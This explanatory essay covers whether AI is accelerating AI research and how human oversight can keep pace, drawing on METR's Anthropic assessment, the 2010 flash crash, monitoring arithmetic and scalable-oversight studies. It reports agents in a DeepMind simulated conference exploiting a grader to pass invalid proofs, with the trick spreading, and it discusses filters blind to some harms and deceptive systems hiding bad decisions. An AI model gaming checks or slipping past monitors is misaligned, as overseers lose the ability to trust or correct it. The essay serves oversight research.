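The best outside evidence on whether AI research has sped up comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR had about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR published the findings in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises in detail.

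METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for METR's choice of analysis method. Other reasonable choices produced estimates from 1.1, which is barely an acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising.

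METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not contribute, though it thinks other factors besides AI probably did when the acceleration began in late 2025. METR based the 80% on judgement after seeing a lot of evidence. No experiment has compared Anthropic's pace with and without AI.

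Readers can't check most of that evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and, according to METR, removed most of what the assessors had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but the removals leave the public relying heavily on METR's judgement. METR adds that even Anthropic's own researchers could interpret much of the hidden evidence in several ways.

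A discrepancy between Anthropic's public and private statements suggests why outside access is useful. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August the company told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied 1.97. These numbers affect policy because companies tie safety thresholds to them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but says the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

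### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Models improve both because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If computing grows at its old rate, the extra progress has to come from better methods, so researchers must find them two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. The faster pace also uses up easy ideas sooner, so the labour speed-up has to keep growing to maintain it. Cotra's rough estimate of the speed-up needed at present is ten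 times, equivalent to every researcher doing ten days' work each day.

If progress has doubled and AI is the main cause, the implied speed-up is about tenfold, which is surprisingly close to the speed-up of about twelve times that Anthropic's staff informally report. But anyone who finds a tenfold speed-up hard to believe has a reason to doubt one of those two premises.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raised similar doubts about a smaller figure and an earlier model. Its test for a fourfold speed-up was whether Anthropic would be equally happy to give up all AI if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings and while thinking. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was worth that much.

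Surveys can't settle this. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and found that it provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and METR's previous research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

### The companies' own figures

Anthropic and OpenAI have published many measurements of their agents' work. All of them show an upward trend, but each has a limitation that makes it hard to infer a rate of progress.

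| Company | Measure | Change | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level by spring 2026 | Counts lines, whatever their value |
| Anthropic | Staff's estimate of their own output with AI | 4 times, the median of 130 answers in March 2026 | People judge this poorly |
| Anthropic | Speed-up Claude achieves on a small training program | From 3 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026 | People fixed the goal and the test |
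| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development work that Claude leads | From under 1% in February to 26% in August 2026 | Relies partly on Claude's own ratings |
| OpenAI | Two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finish without help | From 23% in March to 46% in October 2026 | Researchers changed what they delegated |
| OpenAI | Four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents finish without help | From 13% to 35% over the same months | Researchers changed what they delegated |

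The training-program test shows what agents do best. Claude rewrites the code, times it to see whether the change helped, and tries again, under conditions close to those of a game. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast.

Anthropic accepts that an eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If METR's estimate is about right, the pace of progress only doubled. One would expect a gap of that size if chips, experiments and decisions hold back the rest of the work.

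OpenAI's November report, which shares the main title *Research acceleration* (2026) with its September report, found that agents' abilities are very uneven. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. These rates are OpenAI's own estimates, and they don't measure how many worthwhile tasks nobody delegated to agents.

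Agents' workload has grown faster than their success rate. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, an elevenfold increase according to The Rundown AI, and the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team to keep the best agents for three months. But in interviews, researchers still complained about the agents' judgement and "AI slop". When they sampled the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited those ideas to people, though they said agents had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

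Anthropic has tried to measure Claude's research judgement directly. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive direction, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whose choice was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. These results don't show that Claude is the better researcher, because the test included only cases in which the researcher had chosen badly. The increase between models is more informative, assuming that the judging model did not favour answers that resembled its own.

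### Questions without a ready-made score

Agents do much worse when they have to work out for themselves what a good answer would look like. Kirgis and colleagues tested this with two papers that had been submitted to a leading AI conference but were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a prediction model no longer resemble the data it was built for. The researchers gave each paper's research question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, which had six days, $3,000 of model usage, chips for experiments and web access. The people who had written the papers then graded the results as they would any conference submission.

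They rejected both papers, scoring the personas paper 2 and the prediction paper 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. The agents coped with the engineering but presented the work badly. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although most of the twelve collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in endless errors. But both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have disqualified them before review. The personas paper had no charts or other visuals in its main text, while the original had 15. It cited 16 works, compared with 52 in the original, and the prediction paper cited 36, compared with 69 in its original.

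The agents gave up on their best ideas too early. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few ways of detecting a change in the data, none of which worked, and concluded that no method of that kind would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this inference "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and repeatedly told the agents that the work was not good enough, but the agents added caveats and kept the same basic design.

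Those AI reviews mixed trivial complaints with many of the faults that the human experts later found. Agents might therefore be able to practise research as AlphaZero practised chess, with AI reviewers' judgments as the reward. The experiment can't show whether that would work, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had spent months on their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but newer models have appeared since.

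Anthropic's AI agents outperformed two human researchers in an experiment on how weak models can supervise stronger ones, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule.

All of this is consistent with METR's estimate. Progress can double while people choose the direction and agents do most of the work, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. The disagreement is about how much that missing ability matters. Anthropic argues that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Agents are good at this kind of work. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the work at leading companies depends on open-ended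 research and how much on improving a known score.

If Anthropic is right, weak judgement will slow the feedback loop without stopping it. AlphaGo Zero gives some reason for doubt, because it improved very rapidly under a fixed procedure and then levelled off until people changed the procedure. Research agents can change more than AlphaGo Zero could, including the code that trains their successors, but they may still run short of good ideas about what to change.

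### What AlphaGo Zero was evidence for

People argued about how suddenly AI might improve long before anyone could measure its effect on research. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated whether a single AI project could rapidly outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, through a few deep insights into design and an AI that improved itself. Hanson expected capability to come from a vast stock of knowledge and specialised tools, which many organisations would build and trade, so no single project would get far ahead.

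When DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, Yudkowsky saw it as evidence for his side. The program discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go, and it was stronger than its predecessor and simpler in design. One laboratory had built it without needing specialised parts from a wide range of suppliers. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never beating a professional to far surpassing all of them. Yudkowsky pointed out that this had happened without any AI redesigning itself, so sudden progress did not require the self-improvement on which most of his argument relied.

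Hanson replied that computer science had long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was an impressive addition to them. But most useful software combines many such tools in complicated ways, and he expected that AI able to do most human jobs would too. He therefore considered one more simple tool weak evidence either way, and thought the complexity of the most broadly capable systems would be better evidence.

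By that test, later events favour Yudkowsky on design. AlphaZero learned three games with one method, and a modern language model uses a single network of fairly simple basic design to write software, prove theorems and answer medical questions. Hanson was closer to the truth about knowledge, because language models learned from an enormous amount of human writing. AlphaGo Zero's success without human games was a poor guide to how general AI would develop.

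Events so far also support Hanson's doubt that one project would race ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, released their proofs of VP ≠ VNP in the same month. Progress across the industry has been fast but fairly regular. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found that the best score on its public capabilities index rose in a straight line from September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models not trained to reason at length before answering. In November 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten that trend. In another analysis, Epoch AI cautioned that the 2024 acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

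Neither AlphaGo Zero nor the early language models could test Yudkowsky's central claim, because none of them did much to design its successor. METR's data come closer to testing it, but they fit more than one account. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump when its Mythos model arrived, with no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models that METR included make that reading much harder to defend. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fitted quite well.

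A jump may come from one unusually large model or one good idea, and may not happen again. Even if the pace doubled permanently, that would not be an explosion. In the growth model, when λ is greater than β, each doubling of capability is quicker than the last. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds in this way, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Twelve months of scores from one company are too few to show whether the pace is compounding or doubled once and then held steady.

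## Machines that act faster than people can check

Agents can outpace human oversight simply by doing damage faster than people can find and stop it, as the machines do in Wiener's bottle factory example. This doesn't require good research judgement, or even much intelligence.

Oversight works as a feedback loop with four steps. People observe what a system has done, understand whether it matters, decide on a correction and act. The system keeps working during all four. If it works at a steady rate, then:

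harmful actions before correction = r × p × D

Here r is the number of actions per hour, p is the share that are harmful, and D is the number of hours from the first harmful action until the correction takes effect.

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions an hour and 1% are harmful. The problem takes four hours to show up in a report. The staff need an hour to work out what happened, half an hour to agree on what to do and half an hour to do it. By then the agents have taken 600 harmful actions. An off switch that worked instantly would cut this only to 550, while getting the report two hours sooner would cut it to 400. If the agents become twice as fast and the staff don't, all three totals of harmful actions double.

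Assuming a steady rate often underestimates the harm a delay can cause. Suppose one agent discovers a harmful shortcut and the number using it doubles every five minutes. After 15 minutes 8 agents are using it, and after 30 minutes 64 are, so doubling the delay from 15 to 30 minutes multiplies the number by eight.

### Reading 60 actions out of 10,000

If an AI takes 10,000 actions an hour, a person who spends a minute on each can check 60 of them, or 0.6%. If 100 of the 10,000 are harmful and the person picks at random, there is about a 55% chance (0.99⁶⁰) that all 60 are harmless.

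Random checks are still a decent way to discover a common problem. After five hours, the chance that a reader has missed every harmful action falls to 5%, and five people reading at the same time would reach that level in one hour. But the checks stop almost none of the harmful actions, because the reader sees on average fewer than one of the 100 each hour. If only one of the 10,000 actions is disastrous, the reader has a 0.6% chance of seeing it.

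An automated filter can greatly improve the odds that the person sees a harmful action. If it flags 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, it flags 585 actions an hour, 90 of them harmful, and the person reads 60 of the 585. The danger is a kind of harm that the filter doesn't detect. In the last row of the table, it flags only one of the 100 harmful actions.

| How the person picks 60 actions | Harmful actions read per hour, on average | Chance of missing all of them |
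|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.6 | 55% |
| From those a good filter flags | 9.2 | Under 0.01% |
| From those a filter blind to this kind of harm flags | 0.12 | 88% |

A person using the blind filter does worse than one who picks actions to check at random, so it makes sense to keep some random checks. Ten random checks an hour would have about a 91% chance of finding at least one harmful action within a day. Even with the good filter, most of the harm remains unless the company hires ten people to read everything the filter flags.

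According to Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026), some 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. If each took one action a minute, a person reading 60 actions an hour would see one in every 30,000. Anthropic uses automated monitors to check actions before the agents carry them out.

### Thirteen minutes in May 2010

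The best-documented case of machines outpacing their overseers involves unintelligent trading programs. On 6 May 2010 a mutual fund company set a program to sell 75,000 E-mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion. E-mini futures are contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of US shares. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated what followed. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes their report at length.

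The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This created a feedback loop, because any rise in trading volume made the program sell faster. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that fast traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds. The program's sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size had taken over five hours, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

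| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The sale began |
| 2:45:28 | Buyers' waiting orders had fallen below 1% of their early level, and the exchange's computers paused trading in the futures |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed and prices stabilised |
| 2:51 | The program stopped selling |
| 3:08 | The futures were back near their price before the fall |

The crash didn't depend on a malfunction in the fast traders' computers. Kirilenko and colleagues compared the day of the crash with the three days before it and found that high-frequency traders kept to their usual pattern as prices fell. But the combined holdings of the firms that normally act as intermediaries between buyers and sellers never exceeded 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

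The exchange's safeguard was designed to detect a chain reaction in which falling prices trigger automatic sell orders that push prices down further. It paused trading for five seconds when such orders would have moved the price more than six index points. During the pause, traders could still place, change or cancel orders. The exchange then set a new price by auction, as it does at the start of each day.

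Nobody could have diagnosed the problem in five seconds. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the regulators released their full findings on 30 September, nearly five months later. The pause avoided the slow steps of the loop because a machine triggered it under a rule that people had agreed on beforehand.

But it protected only the futures. Individual shares kept falling, and between 2:40 and 3:00 investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Many of the orders came from ordinary customers.

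### A cheat that spread in 27 minutes

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a simulated mathematics conference that Google DeepMind ran in 2026 with 100 agents, all using its Gemini 3.1 Pro model. The agents had to prove 71 conjectures in Lean. They could message each other, and every proof that passed the automatic grader went into a library that all of them could read. The first agent to submit an accepted proof of a conjecture got permanent credit for it.

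In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems honestly. Then one agent found a way to make the grader accept invalid proofs. The grader added these proofs to the library, where other agents studied them and learned the trick. Within 27 minutes of the discovery, the agents had used it to get all 34 remaining problems marked as solved.

Only 14% of the agents cheated, and 62% never noticed anything wrong. The other 24% objected, and some sent accurate reports through what they understood to be a channel to the organisers. Nobody was reading that channel, so the researchers saw the complaints only after the run.

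Slow correction also changed how agents behaved. Their instructions warned that the organisers would detect any cheating and give it no credit. About five agents refused to cheat at first but cheated later. One of them had seen others get away with cheating and reasoned that the warning looked like a bluff.

The experiment doesn't show that people would have been too slow, because the researchers wanted to see how the agents would collaborate and weren't trying to supervise them live. The fake solutions arrived every 48 seconds on average. If they came at a steady rate, someone who froze the contest ten minutes after the discovery would have saved about 21 of the 34 problems. That person would have had to be reading the complaints and have the authority to stop the run because of a single complaint.

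### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths.

US forces were using Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that uses AI to help select targets. Newsweek reported in November that Maven had helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one about every 86 seconds. That is the rate for the whole operation, and it doesn't measure how long people spent on each target. Fifty teams working in parallel could have spent over an hour on each one.

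The cause of the strike is disputed. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site. The retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, summarises Bloomberg's account of a review that the Pentagon had not published by late November. The headline overstates the review's findings, which list heavy reliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

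Most of these statements could be true together. A person may well have approved a target that the system recommended from an old image. If so, the most important delay was in the first step of the loop, since the image was out of date before anyone made a decision. Analysts working slowly from the same image might have made the same mistake. But Erfan also reports that the system was doing work that used to take analysts hours, during which someone might have asked how old the image was.

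US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and begun using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). That could help if the new checks use more recent information, but not if they only reprocess the same information. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early US experiments with military AI in Somalia and found that civilian harm had increased, with no evidence that the AI reduced it. Harm can rise during an air campaign for many reasons, so this doesn't establish that the AI caused the increase.

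### Defences that act in time

The clearest success for automatic pauses is the five-second one in 2010, although nobody can know whether prices would have recovered without it. A short, rare pause does little harm, but it needs a warning sign that a computer can measure, and many kinds of harm don't provide one. At the mathematics conference, an obvious sign would have been the rate of accepted proofs, but that only doubled when the cheating began, from one every 92 seconds to one every 48, and the rise would have looked like good news. A pause may also need to be longer in some cases. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisory committee thought five seconds had worked well but might be too short after a major news event.

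Rate limits reduce harm by slowing everything down, including useful work. To let one person read every action in the earlier example, the company would have to give up 99.4% of its agents' output. It makes more sense to limit only the actions that can do serious damage, such as payments or deletions. The limit also has to be a fixed number. The 2010 program had a limit of sorts, 9% of recent volume, but it rose as trading increased during the panic. A limit on each agent is similarly weak if the company can start a thousand more agents.

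Slowing communication between agents is another kind of rate limit. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes experiments that planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents. In some experiments, the agents sat on a grid, each with six neighbours. A trick that passes only between neighbours needs at least nine steps to reach everyone, while a shared library can spread it in one. However, some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had, so isolating the first cheater would not have prevented all the cheating. Slower communication also delays warnings. At DeepMind's conference, the fraud spread through a shared library, and the honest agents found it by reading that library.

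Requiring approval before irreversible steps removes the delay in checking where it matters most, because someone has to look before the harm can happen. But the system then has to wait for a person. If 1% of the 10,000 hourly actions need approval and the approver takes a minute over each, the queue grows by 40 requests an hour and reaches 320 by the end of an eight-hour day. To keep up, the approver has to decide each one in 36 seconds, and at some point starts approving out of habit. Approval also fails when harm builds up from many small steps that each look reversible, or when the approver couldn't judge the decision even with unlimited time. If Petraeus is right about Minab, the strike went ahead with human approval.

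AI reviewers are the only one of these defences that can check every action without slowing the work to human speed. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change first. In a test on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's chatbot site. This is useful because human engineers had let those bugs through, but the reviewer would still have missed two thirds of them. Adding a second reviewer with the same success rate would reduce the share missed to about 44% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, but wouldn't reduce it at all if both missed the same bugs.

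Investigators face the same trade-off after an incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) had to rely heavily on often unreliable AI agents to review more than a thousand very long transcripts.

These defences probably work better together. The agents that objected at DeepMind's conference were already good reviewers, but their complaints had no way to trigger a pause. A rule that froze the contest once several agents had independently reported the same flaw might have saved most of the problems. Agents could abuse such a rule by filing false complaints, so a person would still have to decide when to restart. That person could take an hour to decide without the damage growing.

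### Brakes and autopilots

People already trust machines that act far too fast for anyone to check each action. Anti-lock brakes release and reapply the pressure on a wheel many times a second, and an autopilot corrects an aircraft's course continuously while the pilots do something else. If this is acceptable, a machine's speed can't be a problem by itself.

Engineers do most of their checking of a car's braking system before anyone drives it. The system has one job, uses a few sensors and controls one thing. Engineers can test it on ice, gravel and wet roads, and the version they test behaves like the version they sell. They can therefore come close to the certainty Wiener demanded of a machine nobody can interrupt. A general agent may receive any request, use any program on a computer and read text that someone wrote to mislead it, so tests can cover only a small part of what it may encounter.

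Even a machine with a narrow purpose needs testing in realistic conditions. The 2010 sell program had a purpose about as narrow as a brake's, and it followed its instructions. It did damage because other programs reacted to its sales and it reacted to theirs. A car's brakes don't create this kind of feedback, because the road doesn't react to them.

Companies can still give some agents jobs that, like a brake's, are narrow enough to test in advance. An agent might, for example, reorder stock only from approved suppliers, up to a fixed total each day. Its owner can test it on last year's orders and work out the most money it could waste before the next audit. If the owner can afford to lose that much, nobody needs to check each order.

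## Judging decisions better than one's own

Having time to check a decision helps only if the person checking can tell whether the decision is good. In March 2016, AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol baffled the experts watching. Google Arts & Culture recounts that one commentator double-checked the screens in case there had been a mistake, and Gigaom puts the odds of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. The Future of Life Institute reported that many commentators suspected AlphaGo's surprise moves in that game were errors, but the moves later turned out to have given the program an advantage.

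Lee won the fourth game with his most famous move of the match, move 78, which Go professionals called "God's Touch", according to an interview published by the University of Toronto. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that Redmond, a top-ranked professional who commentated on the match, reviewed the game and became convinced that the move didn't work and that AlphaGo had answered it badly. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) describes an early AlphaGo move in the fifth game that seemed wrong but may have been a clever new idea.

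Suppose a program makes 1,000 decisions and 50 of them look wrong to an expert. Of those 50, 45 are better than what the expert would have done and 5 are real mistakes. If the expert overrules all 50, this prevents the 5 mistakes but loses the 45 better decisions. If the expert accepts all 50, the check achieves nothing. To do better, the expert would need to tell the mistakes from the better decisions, and the expert lacks that skill. The 950 decisions that look fine may also include bad ones, and a deceptive system would hide its bad decisions there.

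Checking the program's own confidence estimate doesn't solve this. KataGo still put its chance of winning above 99% while the cyclic attack was surrounding its stones. In Go the result eventually shows whether the estimate was right, but in other work the result may come too late to be useful, or never. People can also monitor how a system reaches a decision, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that the most capable models are becoming harder to monitor.

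That leaves two broad approaches. People can learn enough from the machine to judge its decisions better, or they can set up the evaluation so that they need to understand less.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

A chess program can show a grandmaster its best move, but seeing one move isn't enough to learn the idea behind it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that people didn't already have, and then to teach people those ideas.

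When AlphaZero evaluates a position, its network produces long lists of intermediate numbers. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a set of weights, v, for one of these lists, z. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score, v · z, for how strongly the position shows the concept. To find a concept, they compared a line of play that AlphaZero had chosen with lines that its search had examined and rejected. They looked for the smallest weights that satisfied this condition at every move:

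v · z (chosen line) ≥ v · z (rejected line)

The weights measure something that AlphaZero's preferred plan produces more of than the alternatives do. Reversing the inequality finds plans that prevent something. Nobody has to name the concept in advance, but the method can miss ideas that a weighted sum doesn't capture.

Schut and colleagues first tested whether they could teach each candidate concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right moves for it, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then compared AlphaZero's games with human games and removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts as not new enough. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both tests. Many candidates were already familiar or applied to only one position, so the share rejected doesn't measure what people can't learn.

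Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800. Each first solved puzzles built around three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The puzzle counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and the study design.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Puzzles solved |
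|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0 of 12, then 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4 of 12, then 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3 of 12, then 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 of 16, then 7 of 16 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, its natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, where Black could chase it back to e3 with a pawn. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king. In one line, this lets White give up the queen, the most valuable piece, several moves later and still come out ahead, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever". That player had solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and solved two of four afterwards.

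Together, the four players gave 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 out of 52 after it. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and the last set of puzzles may have been easier than the first. All four received the lesson, so there was no untaught group to compare them with. Even after studying AlphaZero's solutions, some of the best players in the world missed more than half of the new puzzles. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about giving up material for space, but chose a different move from AlphaZero's in a final-test puzzle on the same theme. Players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then rejected it.

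A deeper limitation of the scoring as a test of oversight is that grandmasters earn points for agreeing with AlphaZero, so their scores can't show whether they would notice if it were wrong. An overseer needs to recognize both an AI's good decisions and its mistakes, and learning to do the first doesn't guarantee the second. Go professionals trained with KataGo for years without discovering that it misjudges large rings of stones.

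### Human Go after AlphaGo

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analyzed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, they had KataGo simulate 10,000 continuations and compared the human move's chance of winning with that of KataGo's choice. The quality of human play barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee in 2016 and strong programs became available the following year.

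Players also departed from known sequences earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence never before seen in their data. These new moves used to score 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves, but after 2016 the difference shrank to 0.09 points. Familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and new ones by 1.11.

Several results suggest that players learned more than the moves the programs recommended, although memorising those moves could explain some of the improvement. The human moves that differed from KataGo's choice, about 60% of the total, also improved. So did moves 21 to 50, even though 99% of games no longer matched any known sequence by move 21. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's recommendations, which a memorised sequence would not have prepared them for.

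This before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, although the long flat period makes a coincidence less likely. KataGo also did the grading, so if players picked up its mistaken preferences along with its good ones, the index would count both as improvement.

Whatever people learned from Go programs, the programs remained much stronger. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, still needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo in 2026, a decade after AlphaGo's match with Lee. Go is also unusually well suited to human learning, because professionals can study one unchanging game full time and replay any position against the program. A manager who oversees an AI system across many kinds of work has no comparable training.

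### Debate before a weaker judge

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let weaker judges supervise stronger systems. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two strong systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides which is right. The judge doesn't have to find the flaw in a bad answer, because the opposing system has an incentive to point it out.

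Chess shows why this might work. Suppose one debater says a move wins and the other says it loses. Assuming 30 legal moves in each position, there are about 590 trillion sequences of ten moves, far too many for the judge to examine. But each debater can choose the best moves for its side, so the argument follows just one of those sequences. If it ends with one player a queen ahead, even a beginner can see who was right.

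Debate assumes that the dispute can be reduced to something the judge understands. That is plausible when a move loses a queen, but much less plausible for a move like AlphaGo's move 37, whose benefits appeared gradually and all over the board. After seeing ten more moves, a weak judge might still not know whether it was good. The debaters must also actually oppose each other, because two systems that cooperate could agree on a false story. Finally, the true answer must be no harder to argue for than the false one, which is doubtful when the true answer is more complicated.

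In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested debate with many language models. Two debaters argued for three rounds, and the judge saw only the transcript, not the source material. On three of the four question sets, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. On the fourth, greater capability made little difference for judges or debaters. Earlier studies had also found that interacting with a stronger system could make a judge more accurate.

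These results suggest that improving the judge is worthwhile, but they are weaker evidence about a judge who is far less capable than the debaters, which is the situation the method was designed for.

### Honest and dishonest advisers

A small experiment on the forum LessWrong tested a similar idea on people. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes a game in which a weak player, Alex, faced a computer opponent while being advised by three stronger players. Zane was the honest adviser, and the other two were trying to make Alex lose. Alex knew that some of the advice was dishonest but didn't know who was giving it.

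Zane roughly estimated Alex's rating at 800 to 900, the advisers' at 1500 to 1600 and the computer's at 1200 to 1300. Under the Elo formula, a player of Alex's strength would score about 9% against that computer without help. Alex won, playing only moves that at least one adviser had suggested, and found it much easier to judge suggestions than to come up with moves. Debate and most other forms of scalable oversight depend on that difference in difficulty.

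The details in *Deception Chess* are less reassuring. At the end, Alex thought there was a 70% chance that one of the dishonest advisers was the honest one. That adviser had given mostly good advice to build trust, and the computer's position collapsed before the adviser could exploit that trust. The same adviser made up a risk that the queen would get trapped, to steer Alex away from a move all three advisers thought was best. The risk turned out to be real, so the attempted sabotage saved Alex from a serious mistake. Later, Zane honestly recommended giving up a pawn to reach a winning endgame, but Alex rejected the idea because it looked suspicious.

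The best moves of a stronger player often look strange, so a judge on guard against deception may reject the advice that would help most. Zane wondered afterwards whether it would have been better not to suggest strange-looking moves. But an honest adviser who recommends only what the judge already finds plausible can't pass on much of their extra skill.

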